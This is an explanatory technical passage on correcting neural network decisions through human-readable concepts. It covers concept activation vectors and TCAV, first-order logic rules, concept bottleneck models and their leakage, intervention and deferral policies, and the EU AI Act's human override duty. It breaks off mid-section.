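# Correcting neural network decisions through human-readable concepts and logical rules

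## What concepts, exemplars and logical rules are, and what it means to override a network

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an answer through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before and computes a new list. Training adjusts the weights in those computations until the answers match a set of labelled examples, but nobody decides what the numbers in the middle layers stand for. Research on concept-based explanation tries to match those numbers to properties people have words for, such as "striped" or "asymmetric lesion". Neurosymbolic AI, a related field, connects networks to logical rules. Both can help people correct a network, because someone who can see which property or rule went wrong has some chance of fixing it.

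### A zebra that came out as a dog

*Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2021) opens with a photograph of a zebra that an image classifier labels "African hunting dog". Its experiments on natural images use ResNet18, a standard 18-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Just before it answers, ResNet18 reduces a photograph to 512 numbers, which are called the photograph's representation, or activation vector, at that layer. The last step multiplies these numbers by a set of weights for each class and adds up the products to give the class a score (a logit). The network chooses the class with the highest score, which for the zebra photograph was "African hunting dog".

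Reading the 512 numbers would not show a person what went wrong. If the 212th is 0.83, nobody can tell whether that is high, or whether it relates to stripes, fur or dry grass, because a network usually spreads a property over many numbers and mixes several properties in each. Checking the multiplications would not help either, since every one could be correct. The usual alternative is a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect the answer. It might highlight the animal's flank without showing whether the problem was the flank's pattern, colour or outline.

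Abid and colleagues' explanation is that the stripes in the photograph are faint, and that with more stripes the network would have classified it as a zebra. A person can understand this and check it against the photograph, but computing it requires working out what "more stripes" means in a 512-dimensional space.

### Turning examples into a direction

A concept, for present purposes, is a named property that a person can recognise in an input. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, found a way to locate one inside a network that somebody else has already trained. Write $f_l(x)$ for the representation of input $x$ at layer $l$, and $h_{l,k}$ for the rest of the network, from that layer up to the score for class $k$. The procedure for "striped" goes like this:

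1. Collect photographs of striped things, and a second set of random photographs.
2. Run both sets through the network and record $f_l(x)$ for each.
3. Fit a linear classifier to the recorded lists. It finds a vector $v$ and a number $b$ such that $v \cdot f_l(x) + b$ is positive for striped photographs and negative for the others, as far as possible.
4. Scale $v$ to length 1 and keep it.

The small classifier is a probe, a model that predicts a concept from a network's representation. Its boundary is a hyperplane, a flat surface through the space of activations. The vector $v$ is normal to the hyperplane, meaning at right angles to it, and points to the striped side. Kim and colleagues call $v$ a concept activation vector, or CAV. Training the probe doesn't change the network.

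The examples don't have to come from the network's training data, and only a few are needed. Kim and colleagues got usable vectors from 30 image-search pictures per concept. Abid and colleagues used 100 positive and 100 negative examples for each of 170 concepts, and discarded only the two whose probes scored below 70% on held-out examples.

With a direction for stripes in hand, it becomes possible to ask how much stripes matter to the zebra score. Nudge the representation a tiny distance $\epsilon$ along $v$ and see how fast the score changes:

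$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v$$

This is a directional derivative. The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ lists how the score responds to each number in the layer, and the dot product with $v$ weights those responses by the components of the "striped" direction and adds them up. Suppose a layer has only two numbers and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. If the gradient of the zebra score for one photograph is $(2, -1)$, the derivative is $1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$, so more stripes would raise the score. If the gradient for another photograph is $(-1, 0.5)$, the derivative is $-0.2$, so more stripes would lower it.

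Testing with CAVs (TCAV) summarizes these derivatives for a whole class as the share of the class's images for which the derivative is positive. If 80 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive derivative, the TCAV score of "striped" for "zebra" is 0.8. Only the sign matters, so a derivative of 0.001 counts as much as one of 10. At the layer with the 512 numbers, the score can only be 0 or 1, because only a weighted sum follows that layer and the gradient is therefore the same for every photograph. Intermediate scores come from earlier layers.

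A probe trained on any two sets of photographs will produce a direction, even if that direction is meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV repeatedly, typically 500 times, against different random photographs, and keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, another image classifier, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test.

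### How far to believe the direction

An accurate probe shows that the information is in the representation, but not that the network uses it. The derivative is used to test that. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) examines both questions outside image recognition, in systems that grade the speech of language learners.

Kim and colleagues tested the second question in a setting where they could also find the answer another way. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, wrote a caption in each, and trained four networks on versions of the data in which the captions were wrong to different degrees. They then removed the captions, so a network that still did well must have been using the picture. For cabs, all four networks relied mostly on the picture. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions got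 worse. The TCAV scores closely matched these results in both classes. This is good evidence, though it comes from a toy problem in which the two candidate concepts were known beforehand and largely unrelated.

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) showed that a concept activation vector (CAV) labelled "striped" can also encode "red" if the two tend to occur together. The score for stripes then includes the effect of redness, a problem the paper calls entanglement. A CAV can also depend on position, so that it represents stripes on the left of the image more than stripes in general. CAVs from different layers are not equivalent either, since in general no vector added in a later layer has the same effect on every input as adding the concept's CAV in an earlier one. The paper recommends continuing to use CAVs, but computing them at several layers and testing for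 the overlaps one would expect. These problems matter more for correcting a network than for interpreting it, because pushing a representation towards "striped" also pushes it towards whatever is entangled with "striped".

The vector also depends on how it is computed. *α-TCAV* (2026) treats a CAV as a random quantity, since a different sample of examples would have produced a different vector. *ConEx* (2026) drops the classifier and subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones, because earlier work found this more stable under small disturbances.

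A list of concepts with respectable scores may still be missing the one that decides the case, because nobody thought to test it. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) points out that a concept may be related to an answer without being enough to explain it. In its example, the answer is 1 when an odd number of yes-or-no features are "yes", so someone who knows all the features but one can only guess.

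### Two jobs for an example

The photographs in step 1 are concept exemplars, which are example inputs, or parts of inputs, that help define a concept. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) describes a concept as a two-way link between a symbol and a set of things. For example, one can go from the word "red" to the red objects and from those objects back to the word. Exemplars are useful in both directions.

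Starting from a word, a person picks examples that define the concept for the probe. A dermatologist with no programming skills could specify "asymmetric" this way. The same method works for a confounder, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not in general. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) treats the suspected confounder as the concept and measures how sensitive the network is to it. The negative examples matter as much as the positive ones. If every striped photograph was taken outdoors and all the others indoors, the probe may well learn "outdoors". In a skin cancer task, Nicolson and colleagues found that a different choice of negatives substantially changed the meaning of a CAV.

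A quick way to find out what a concept vector represents is to look at the photographs the system ranks closest to it. Kim and colleagues made a concept activation vector (CAV) for "CEO" and used it to sort photographs of stripes by how closely their activations aligned with it. The top three showed pinstripes, which suggests that the "CEO" vector is strongly associated with business suits. This check is useful because a vector's name only reflects what the person who chose its examples had in mind.

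### Rules about zebras, and rules about herds

Concepts say what is in the picture. A rule says what follows from it:

$$\forall x\,\big(\text{Striped}(x) \wedge \text{HorseShaped}(x) \rightarrow \text{Zebra}(x)\big)$$

In words, the rule is that for every $x$, if $x$ is striped and $x$ is horse-shaped, then $x$ is a zebra. This is a sentence of first-order logic, which has three main ingredients. Predicates, here Striped, HorseShaped and Zebra, are properties that a thing either has or lacks. Connectives ("and", "or", "not", "implies") join them. Quantifiers are "for all", written $\forall$, and "there exists", written $\exists$. The rule is easy to read and easy to refute with a counterexample, such as a horse in a striped blanket. Networks seldom give a clean true or false, so some systems use fuzzy truth values, which are degrees of truth between 0 and 1.

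Papers in this field often advertise first-order logic, but many of the systems do little that propositional logic, the simpler kind with no variables, cannot do. This is the case when every predicate takes one argument and each rule has a single "for all" at the front. Applying the zebra rule to a photograph, for example, means filling in three truth values and checking "striped and horse-shaped implies zebra", which is propositional logic. Likewise, one such rule follows from another exactly when it would with the quantifiers removed. The "for all" adds only that the rule applies to every image, which a user would have assumed anyway.

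Scenes with several objects are different. "Every foal has an adult zebra next to it" comes out as

$$\forall x\,\big(\text{Foal}(x) \rightarrow \exists y\,(\text{AdultZebra}(y) \wedge \text{NextTo}(x,y))\big)$$

NextTo relates two things. The "there exists" sits inside the "for all" because each foal may have a different adult beside it. One could write the rule without quantifiers for a photograph of ten animals, using a hundred separate facts about which animal is next to which, but that version would not work for a photograph of eleven. In *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) also distinguish concepts, which are one-place predicates, from relations such as "is part of" or "is close to", which take two or more arguments. In their judgment, work on concept-based explanation has barely explored such relations. In *Symbols and Neurons*, a July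 2026 review of 273 studies that combine symbols with deep learning, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano found that rule sets and decision trees are still the most common form of explanation.

### Four things a person can change

One of the networks that Kim and colleagues examined grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. It often graded mild cases as moderate. They used TCAV to find a likely reason, which was that a kind of aneurysm typical of moderate disease also had a high score for the mild grade. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight, but TCAV only analyzes a network and can't change it. She could replace the grade with her own, but that would override only the output. The system would stay the same and may well make the same mistake on the next mild case. To override the reasoning, she would have to change something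 that comes before the output, and there are four candidates.

A person can override *the concept values of one input*. Someone who sees stripes on the zebra can raise "striped" for that photograph. Concept bottleneck models are designed to allow this, because they predict concepts first and compute the answer from them. In an ordinary network, it means moving the representation along a CAV. In the invented layer with $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, suppose the layer feeds the final scores directly, with weights $(2, -1)$ for zebra and $(1, -1)$ for hunting dog. Each unit of added stripes raises the zebra score by 0.4 and lowers the dog score by 0.2. If the dog leads by 7.5 to 6.6, adding two units puts the zebra ahead by 7.4 to 7.1. Abid and colleagues use a program to search their whole bank of concepts for such a shift. The search favors shifts that alter few concepts, and it may not add a concept that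 is already present or push any concept beyond the largest amount seen in training data. It requires the right answer, so it can diagnose known mistakes but cannot catch new ones. The shift also does not change how the network classifies the next faint zebra.

A person can correct the meaning of a concept by changing its exemplars. For example, if the probe for "striped" was trained only on bold stripes, they can add faint ones and retrain it. If the system computes its answer from the concept, this may change its answers for every image in which stripes matter. In plain TCAV, the network doesn't use the concept activation vector (CAV) to compute its answer, so a better CAV improves only the explanation.

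A network may detect the stripes correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion, as with the horse in the blanket. The person then wants to add "and not wearing a blanket" to the decision rule without changing the concepts. *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2023) surveys ways for users to correct models through explanations. In some of them, the user's edited rules are applied on top of an unchanged model.

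A person can also override a model by changing its weights, which in a simple model can be done by hand. EluciDebug, a system in the same survey, sorts email with a classifier in which each weight belongs to a word, so a user can lower the weight of "baseball". A deep network's weights don't correspond to anything a person could name, so the usual method is to retrain the network, either on extra examples or with a penalty for relying on the wrong feature. Retraining has the widest effect of any override and is the hardest to predict, since it can also change answers that used to be right. Teso and colleagues pass on several design principles, including that users should be able to undo their changes easily. Retraining is awkward to undo, whereas a concept value can simply be changed back.

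### Trust, trustworthiness and the legal duty

Trust is a user's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is how far the system deserves it. Explanations and controls can increase trust without making the system more trustworthy, and questionnaires about how much people trust a system don't measure its trustworthiness. Measuring that requires checking whether the system is right, and whether people follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

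In an experiment, Kim and colleagues showed 50 online workers saliency maps from the caption networks and asked how much the picture and the caption had each mattered to the model. The workers answered correctly 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were "very confident" about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Yeh and colleagues later wrote that people who saw TCAV scores almost always answered correctly, but the 2017 account of the experiment describes no such group, so the comparison is less reliable than it sounds. There is little other evidence to compare it with, since Stan and colleagues found few studies with human subjects in the literature they reviewed.

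Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start date for these duties at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I.

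## Concept bottleneck models: correcting the concepts behind one prediction

Correcting one concept in an ordinary network can shift others that are entangled with it. A concept bottleneck model avoids this by predicting concepts first and then predicting the answer from those concepts alone, so a person can change one value without changing the others. Researchers built such models for recognizing faces and animals in 2009, but networks that went straight from pixels to answers soon overtook them. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the design with modern networks and studied what happens when someone corrects the concepts.

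### Two models in a row

The first part of the model, the concept encoder $g$, turns an input $x$ into a list of concept values $\hat{c} = g(x)$. The second part, the task predictor $f$, turns those values into an answer:

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

To build one from an ordinary network, Koh and colleagues resize one layer so that it has exactly one number per concept. They then train it on examples with labels for the concepts as well as for the answer. New inputs need no concept labels, because $g$ predicts them. (Other methods fit concepts to a network that is already trained.)

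Corrections work because the input affects the answer only through $\hat{c}$. If a network predicted concepts on a separate branch, it would display the same values, but changing them would not change the answer. If it fed both the concepts and the image into the last step, a correction would have some effect, but the image could still supply the evidence that the person had overruled.

Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training the two parts:

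- Independent training fits $g$ to the concept labels and, separately, fits $f$ to the true concept values. When the model is in use, $f$ receives predictions from $g$ that it never saw in training.
- Sequential training fits $g$ first and then trains $f$ on the predictions of $g$, so that $f$ can adapt to the usual errors.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimizing $L_Y + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}$, where $L_Y$ is the error on the answer and $L_{C_j}$ the error on concept $j$.

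The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight joint training gives the concepts. Joint training approaches sequential training as $\lambda$ grows. When $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose bottleneck numbers have no particular meaning.

### One correction, worked through

Suppose $f$ decides whether a bird belongs to a certain species, using two concepts:

$$\text{score} = -1 + 3\,(\text{striped chest}) - 2\,(\text{plain sides})$$

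The logistic function $1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$ turns the score into a probability. For one photograph, the encoder predicts 0.2 for "striped chest" and 0.6 for "plain sides". The score is $-1 + 0.6 - 1.2 = -1.6$, which gives a probability of 0.17, so the model rejects the species. A birder looks at the photograph, sees stripes on the chest and sets the value for "striped chest" to 1. The score becomes $-1 + 3 - 1.2 = 0.8$ and the probability rises to 0.69, so the model now accepts the species.

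A concept intervention replaces a predicted concept value with another and recomputes the answer. The concept doesn't have to cause the answer for this to help. In an example from Koh and colleagues, swelling may accompany severe arthritis without causing it, but correcting the model's value for swelling can still improve its prediction of severity.

### Birds and knees in 2020

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. One was grading arthritis in knee X-rays on a four-level scale, using 10 clinical concepts such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing. The other was identifying which of 200 bird species appeared in each of 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing color.

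The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, where the jointly trained model had a typical error of 0.418 grades, against 0.441 for a standard network. On the birds, the bottleneck models were less accurate. The standard network got the species wrong 17.5% of the time, the joint model 19.9%, and the independent and sequential models about 24%. All three bottleneck models predicted the bird attributes with an error of only about 3%.

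A program then replaced some of the mistaken concept values with labels from the dataset, and accuracy rose well above the standard network's. How much a model gained depended on how it had been trained. In these simulated interventions, the labels stood in for a person's corrections. Most later papers use the same method instead of experiments with human participants.

The bird labels make that method look better than it should. Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having black wings. A correction drawn from these labels describes the species rather than the bird in the photograph, so correcting all 112 attributes comes close to telling the model the species. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) used the uncleaned labels of individual photographs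 for 25 species. Correcting every concept raised their bottleneck model's accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6%, which still left many birds misidentified.

### Leakage

In 2020, Koh and colleagues took high concept accuracy as a sign that a model's concepts matched the true ones and that corrections would therefore work. That inference fails when there is leakage, where the concept values carry information about the answer beyond what the concepts mean.

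Suppose species A and species B both have striped chests. Any value above 0.5 counts as "striped", so a jointly trained encoder can output 0.9 for species A and 0.6 for species B and still have perfect concept accuracy. A task predictor that scores species A as $-7.5 + 10\,(\text{striped chest})$ can then distinguish the two, since 0.9 gives species A a probability of 0.82 and 0.6 gives it 0.18. If a birder correctly sets the value to 1 for a photograph of species B, the probability of species A rises to 0.92 and the model's prediction changes from right to wrong.

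Joint training encourages this, because errors on the answer also adjust the encoder. Sequential training gives the encoder no such incentive, but the task predictor can still learn to use differences in the encoder's decimal values. An independently trained task predictor can't learn to do this, because it is trained only on 0s and 1s. Another precaution is to round the concept values ("hard" concepts, as opposed to "soft" ones). Rounding reduces the extra information that gets through but doesn't eliminate it, since an encoder can also pass on information through its pattern of concept errors.

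A comparison in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much accuracy this can add. On the bird data, four standard bottlenecks, soft or hard and trained jointly or independently, all had a concept accuracy of 95.6%. The soft joint model identified the right species 70.8% of the time, and the other three did so between 63.9% and 65.0% of the time. Better concepts, as measured by concept accuracy, can't explain the difference.

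Skirzyński and colleagues exposed the problem using drawings of fictional robots called Glorps and Drents, whose type depends on a rule the researchers wrote. Some of their bottlenecks got concept labels from CLIP, a model that scores how well words match an image. The researchers gave each bottleneck its own answers back as if they were corrections. For example, if it already judged a concept present, they replaced its number for that concept with the standard value for "present". This changed none of the bottleneck's judgments about which concepts were present, yet accuracy on the corrected robots fell by 11.3 points in one bottleneck with CLIP labels, compared with 14.7 points when the corrections were the true labels. Most of the damage therefore came from overwriting the original numbers.

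The pattern also appeared in real images. On a set of skin lesions, the accuracy of a bottleneck trained on clinicians' concept labels rose from 69.0% to 83.8% when a program corrected every concept. The accuracy of one trained on CLIP labels fell from 69.7% to 60.0% after at most two corrections. On the 25 bird species, the CLIP version started at 84.8%, more than twice the accuracy of the bottleneck with human labels, and fell to 44.5% when the program corrected every concept. The bird figures come from a single training run, but a drop of 40 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

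A long concept list can defeat the bottleneck even without joint training. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe the argument, which comes from earlier work. Write $\phi(x)$ for an ordinary network's last representation and $W\phi(x)$ for its class scores. Put a concept layer $W_C$ in between, followed by a new classifier $W_F$. If $W_C$ is a random square matrix, it almost certainly has an inverse, and choosing $W_F = W W_C^{-1}$ gives

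$$W_F W_C\, \phi(x) = W \phi(x)$$

So 512 meaningless "concepts" computed from ResNet18's 512 numbers would reproduce its original answers exactly. High accuracy therefore doesn't show whether such a model's concepts mean what their names suggest.

### Letting extra information through on purpose

Concept embedding models, which date from 2022, give each concept a list of numbers instead of one. From the image, the encoder computes two vectors for concept $k$, $c_k^+$ for "present" and $c_k^-$ for "absent", along with a probability $p_k$ that the concept is present. It passes on the mixture

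$$\hat{c}_k = p_k\, c_k^+ + (1 - p_k)\, c_k^-$$

A person corrects the concept by setting $p_k$ to 1 or 0. During training, a program does the same to randomly chosen concepts, so the task predictor learns to respond to corrections. But both vectors depend on the image, so they can carry other information even after a correction. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) describes this as leaking extra information from the input, which improves accuracy but makes it harder to know what the answer is based on.

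The best argument for a leaky bottleneck is that concept lists are usually incomplete. If a clinician's list omits a sign that matters, a leaky bottleneck can still use it, but a strict one cannot. This argument can be tested on the robot images because the missing concept is known. The rule depends on whether a robot's feet are pointy or flat, but the concept list names only the six foot shapes that appear in training. In the test images, 40% of the robots have other foot shapes. All six foot concepts are correctly false for those robots, so no correction can show whether their feet are pointy or flat.

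Before any corrections, the concept embedding model was right on 85.8% of these robots overall and the standard bottleneck on 77.6%, so the extra information helped. Correcting every concept narrowed the lead to 87.6% against 85.7%, and neither model beat an end-to-end network's 88%. When the list contained the right foot concept, the standard bottleneck did better after full correction, reaching 92.0% against the embedding model's 89.2%.

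Skirzyński and colleagues also trained probes to detect pointy feet from the embeddings. On robots with unfamiliar feet, the probes were 99% accurate when trained on robots of that kind, but only 30% to 90% accurate when trained on robots with familiar feet. The embeddings contained the missing concept in a form that the task predictor had not learned to use. These results suggest that leakage is useful when the concept list is incomplete and nobody plans to make many corrections, but that it is a poor substitute for adding the missing concept.

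### Attempts to measure it and squeeze it out

Two published measures compare a model's predicted concept values with the true ones. Concept-task leakage is the extra information that a predicted value carries about the answer, and interconcept leakage is the extra information that two predicted values carry about each other. Skirzyński and colleagues computed both on one run of the robot models. The concept embedding model scored about twice as high as the standard bottleneck on both measures. An energy-based variant scored close to zero because it doesn't use its concept values until someone intervenes, and predicts the answer straight from the image instead.

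Galliamov and colleagues try to reduce leakage during training. They maximize

$$I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) - \beta\, I(X;C)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity tells about another, $X$ is the image, $Z$ an inner representation, $C$ the concepts and $Y$ the answer. The last term penalizes concept values for containing more about the image than they need, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. On the birds, the soft joint model improved from 70.8% to about 72.7%, and the hard independent one from 64.4% to about 69%. Results on a dataset of animals were mixed, with several models slightly worse than before. Galliamov and colleagues report substantially lower leakage and more predictable interventions as well. One reason for caution is that the penalty applies to all information about the image, including the part that makes "striped" mean striped, while the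 second term rewards information about the answer, which is what leakage consists of. The concept labels still have to hold the meaning in place.

Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, examine the filters (small pattern detectors) earlier in the network that support each concept. In their opening example, covering the parts of a hummingbird that the concepts describe raises the scores of several of those concepts and makes two of the four concepts shown wrong, but the model still predicts the right species. Their concept integrity score is the geometric mean of how far each group of similar filters supports a single concept and how far each concept's filters fall within a single group. On the bird images, the concept embedding model was more accurate than the standard bottleneck on both concepts and species, but scored lower on integrity, 0.36 against 0.50. Adding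 a training penalty raised the standard model's integrity score to 0.62. Each figure comes from a single run, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that filters grouped neatly by concept may still respond to the wrong part of the picture.

### Choosing which concept to ask about

A birder won't check 112 attributes per photograph, so the system has to choose which ones to ask about. Asking about the concept the encoder is least sure of can waste a question. In the worked example, that concept is "plain sides", at 0.6, but with "striped chest" left at 0.2, the model rejects the species whether or not the sides are plain.

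For models that support a person's decision, Skirzyński and colleagues choose concepts by responsiveness, the probability that the person's reply will change the answer. They estimate it from the model's own predictions. Here the model gives a 0.2 probability that the chest is striped, which would flip the answer, so responsiveness is 0.2 for "striped chest" and 0 for "plain sides". Their program intervenes only when responsiveness exceeds 0.2, so it would not intervene on this bird, even though its chest is striped. Any policy that relies on the encoder's probabilities has this weakness, because those probabilities don't distinguish a confident mistake from a confident correct prediction.

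For automating routine work they use a different score:

$$\frac{q_k(1-q_k)\,\big|h_{k \leftarrow 1} - h_{k \leftarrow 0}\big|}{\text{cost}_k}$$

Here $q_k$ is the predicted probability of concept $k$, and the middle part is how much the answer's probability changes when the concept goes from 0 to 1. For the bird, "striped chest" scores $0.16 \times 0.59 = 0.094$ and "plain sides" scores $0.24 \times 0.32 = 0.076$, assuming both take the same time to check. If the sides took half as long to check, they would come first. The program requests a check of the top concept, updates the answer and repeats until the model's confidence is high enough to decide or no further check would help.

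Checking concepts takes time, which the Sudoku part of the same benchmark takes into account. The task is to decide whether a filled-in board is valid, and the 27 concepts are whether each row, column and block is valid. The model decides the boards it is sure of, aiming for 99% accuracy, and passes the others to a person. When the digits were hard to read, the standard bottleneck decided 58.8% of boards without checks, 70.6% with up to three checks per board, and 88.5% with no limit. Subtracting the share of concepts that a person had to check from these percentages gives the work saved, which was 66.6% both with up to three checks and with no limit. When the digits were easy to read, unlimited checking saved less work than no checking.

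### Who supplies the corrections

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of concepts with text. A vision-language model writes several captions for an image, a program deletes class names and similar giveaways, and a second model classifies the image from the captions alone. The classifier receives no pixels, but some leakage is still possible, since a captioner that recognizes a species may produce captions that hint at it. To find concepts, the method deletes phrases from the captions of correctly classified training images and keeps as concepts the phrases whose removal most lowers the score of the correct class.

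Cagliyan and colleagues then test what they call human intervention by adding one such phrase to the captions of test images and classifying them again. Accuracy rises from 41.7% to 55.5% on birds, and by 12 to 13 points on flowers and everyday objects. But no human is involved. The program looks up each image's true class and adds the phrase most indicative of that class, whether or not the feature is visible in the photograph. The experiment shows that the classifier responds to the phrases in the expected direction. A birder who needs help naming the bird could not make the same correction, because choosing the phrase requires knowing the name. The test images came only from the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong, where there was the most room to improve.

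The robot benchmark is a more careful test because the corrector is given a question about a concept, not the answer. It compares three correctors: one that always gives the true value, a simulated expert who is right 80% of the time on each concept, and a language model that is given the picture. It also uses two rules. Under the balanced rule, Glorps and Drents are equally common. Under the rare-class rule, a robot is a Glorp unless it has an open mouth, flat feet and knees, so 87.5% of robots are Glorps. The table gives accuracy with at most one concept corrected per robot, using a concept list that matches the rule.

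| Rule and model | No correction | Perfect | Simulated expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, standard bottleneck | 84.5% | 91.8% | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Balanced, probabilistic bottleneck | 86.8% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 82.9% |
| Rare class, standard bottleneck | 83.9% | 95.2% | 89.8% | 84.7% |
| Rare class, concept embedding model | 86.4% | 93.2% | 89.0% | 87.3% |
| Rare class, probabilistic bottleneck | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

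Under the rare-class rule, a program that calls every robot a Glorp is right 87.5% of the time. The standard bottleneck scores far above that with perfect corrections, but only 2.3 points above it with the simulated expert's corrections, and below it with the language model's. Asking the expert about more concepts can lower accuracy. Under the balanced rule, it falls from 88.6% with one correction to 86.0% when the expert answers for every concept, probably because someone who is right 80% of the time improves only on concepts that the encoder gets right less often than that.

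The language model is about as accurate as the expert on average, but it does worse as a corrector because its errors are concentrated on knees, which are hard to make out in the drawings. It is right about knees only half the time, and they are the concept that most often needs correcting. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this explanation by swapping only the two correctors' answers on knees. Under the balanced rule, the language model with the expert's knee answers reached 88.5%, and the expert with the language model's knee answers reached 84.0%. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful a corrector will be. The language model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that newer ones have long surpassed, so the gap may be narrower today.

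The probabilistic bottleneck's accuracy stays flat at first for a different reason. The model represents each concept with two learned vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and training fits them to the output of its own concept detector. In the rare-class test, the detector does no better than chance on two of the three concepts that matter. Its output looks the same whether or not a robot has knees, so the two vectors for knees end up almost identical. When a corrector sets "has knees" to "absent", the model replaces one vector with a near copy, and the task predictor receives almost the same input. The model kept classifying every robot as a Glorp. Accuracy rose to 91.6% only after the program had corrected every concept.

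The other two models avoid this because their training links corrected concept values to the answer. The standard bottleneck's task predictor learned from true 0s and 1s, the same values a corrector supplies. In the concept embedding model, random corrections during training push the vectors for "present" and "absent" apart whenever the difference affects the answer. So a model can respond well to corrections on a concept it can't detect on its own, if its training prepared it for them.

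A sensible-looking rule can undo that advantage. Skirzyński and colleagues also forced the weight on knees to be zero or more, as a practitioner might after noticing that both types of robot have knees and that the encoder can't detect them. The true weight is negative, so the constraint set it to zero. Accuracy before corrections went up because the model no longer relied on a noisy value, so a test without corrections would have favored the constrained model. But correcting every concept now gained only 1 to 2 points instead of about 8, because the most useful correction no longer had any effect.

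### Learning when to defer

The policies above decide what to ask without considering who will answer. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, train that judgment into the model. Each concept predictor gets one extra output, written $\bot$, which means "leave this one to the human". The task predictor gets one too, so the model can hand over the final answer as well as the concepts behind it. For each concept or answer $V$, with true value $k_V$, model output $m_V$ and human reply $h_V$, the ideal loss is

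$$\mathbb{1}[m_V \neq \bot]\,\mathbb{1}[m_V \neq k_V] \;+\; \mathbb{1}[m_V = \bot]\,\big(\lambda + \mathbb{1}[h_V \neq k_V]\big)$$

Each $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition in its brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The model pays 1 for its own mistakes. When it defers, it pays a fee $\lambda$ for the person's time, plus 1 if the person is wrong. (This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the one in joint training.)

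The model should therefore defer when its own chance of error is greater than $\lambda$ plus the person's. For example, with a yes-or-no concept, a fee of 0.1 and an expert who is right 80% of the time, the model should defer when its chance of error is above 0.3. If the expert is right only 60% of the time, the threshold rises to 0.5, and the model should never defer, because the more likely of two answers is never wrong more than half the time. If the expert is perfect and there is no fee, the model should defer whenever it has any doubt. Pugnana and colleagues found much the same in their synthetic test, where the system left every final answer to the human when the fee was below 0.05.

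Gradient descent can't minimize a count of mistakes directly, so training uses a smooth substitute that rewards the output $\bot$ on examples where the recorded human label was right. Pugnana and colleagues prove that minimizing the substitute also minimizes the original loss if the predictors share no adjustable weights and errors on the answer don't propagate back to the concepts. These conditions require independent training, which also guards against leakage.

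The method needs a record of how a particular expert, or kind of expert, labels the training examples. Most experts in the experiments are artificial. In the synthetic data, they are right 100%, 80% or 60% of the time. For the bird data, a program generates fallible concept labels from the original annotators' stated uncertainty. One image dataset has real human labels for the final answer, but the experiment assumes that the humans label the concepts perfectly. The loss also weights mistakes on all concepts equally, so the model may refer a concept to the expert even when it has no bearing on the answer. A policy based on responsiveness would skip that concept.

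## Adding concepts to a network that is already trained

Training a concept bottleneck model usually requires concept labels for the whole training set, which few datasets have. It also means replacing any network already trained for the task. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to keep the existing network and make it correctable, using concept labels for a small set of examples.

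Koh and colleagues wrote in 2020 that even if a probe finds a combination of neurons that predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to modify the activations to change that concept alone.

### Three steps and a small calculation

Cut the network at one of its inner layers. The part before the cut, $h$, turns an input into a representation $z = h(x)$, and the part after it, $g$, turns the representation into an answer. A correction then takes three steps:

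1. Train a probe $q$ on the labeled examples to predict the concepts from $z$. This happens only once.
2. Take the user's concept values $c'$ and find the representation $z'$ closest to $z$ for which the probe gives those values.
3. Pass $z'$ through $g$ and report the new answer.

Step 2 is an optimization problem: minimize the distance $d(z, z')$ subject to $q(z') = c'$. A probe that outputs probabilities never reaches exactly 1, so Laguna and colleagues solve a looser version:

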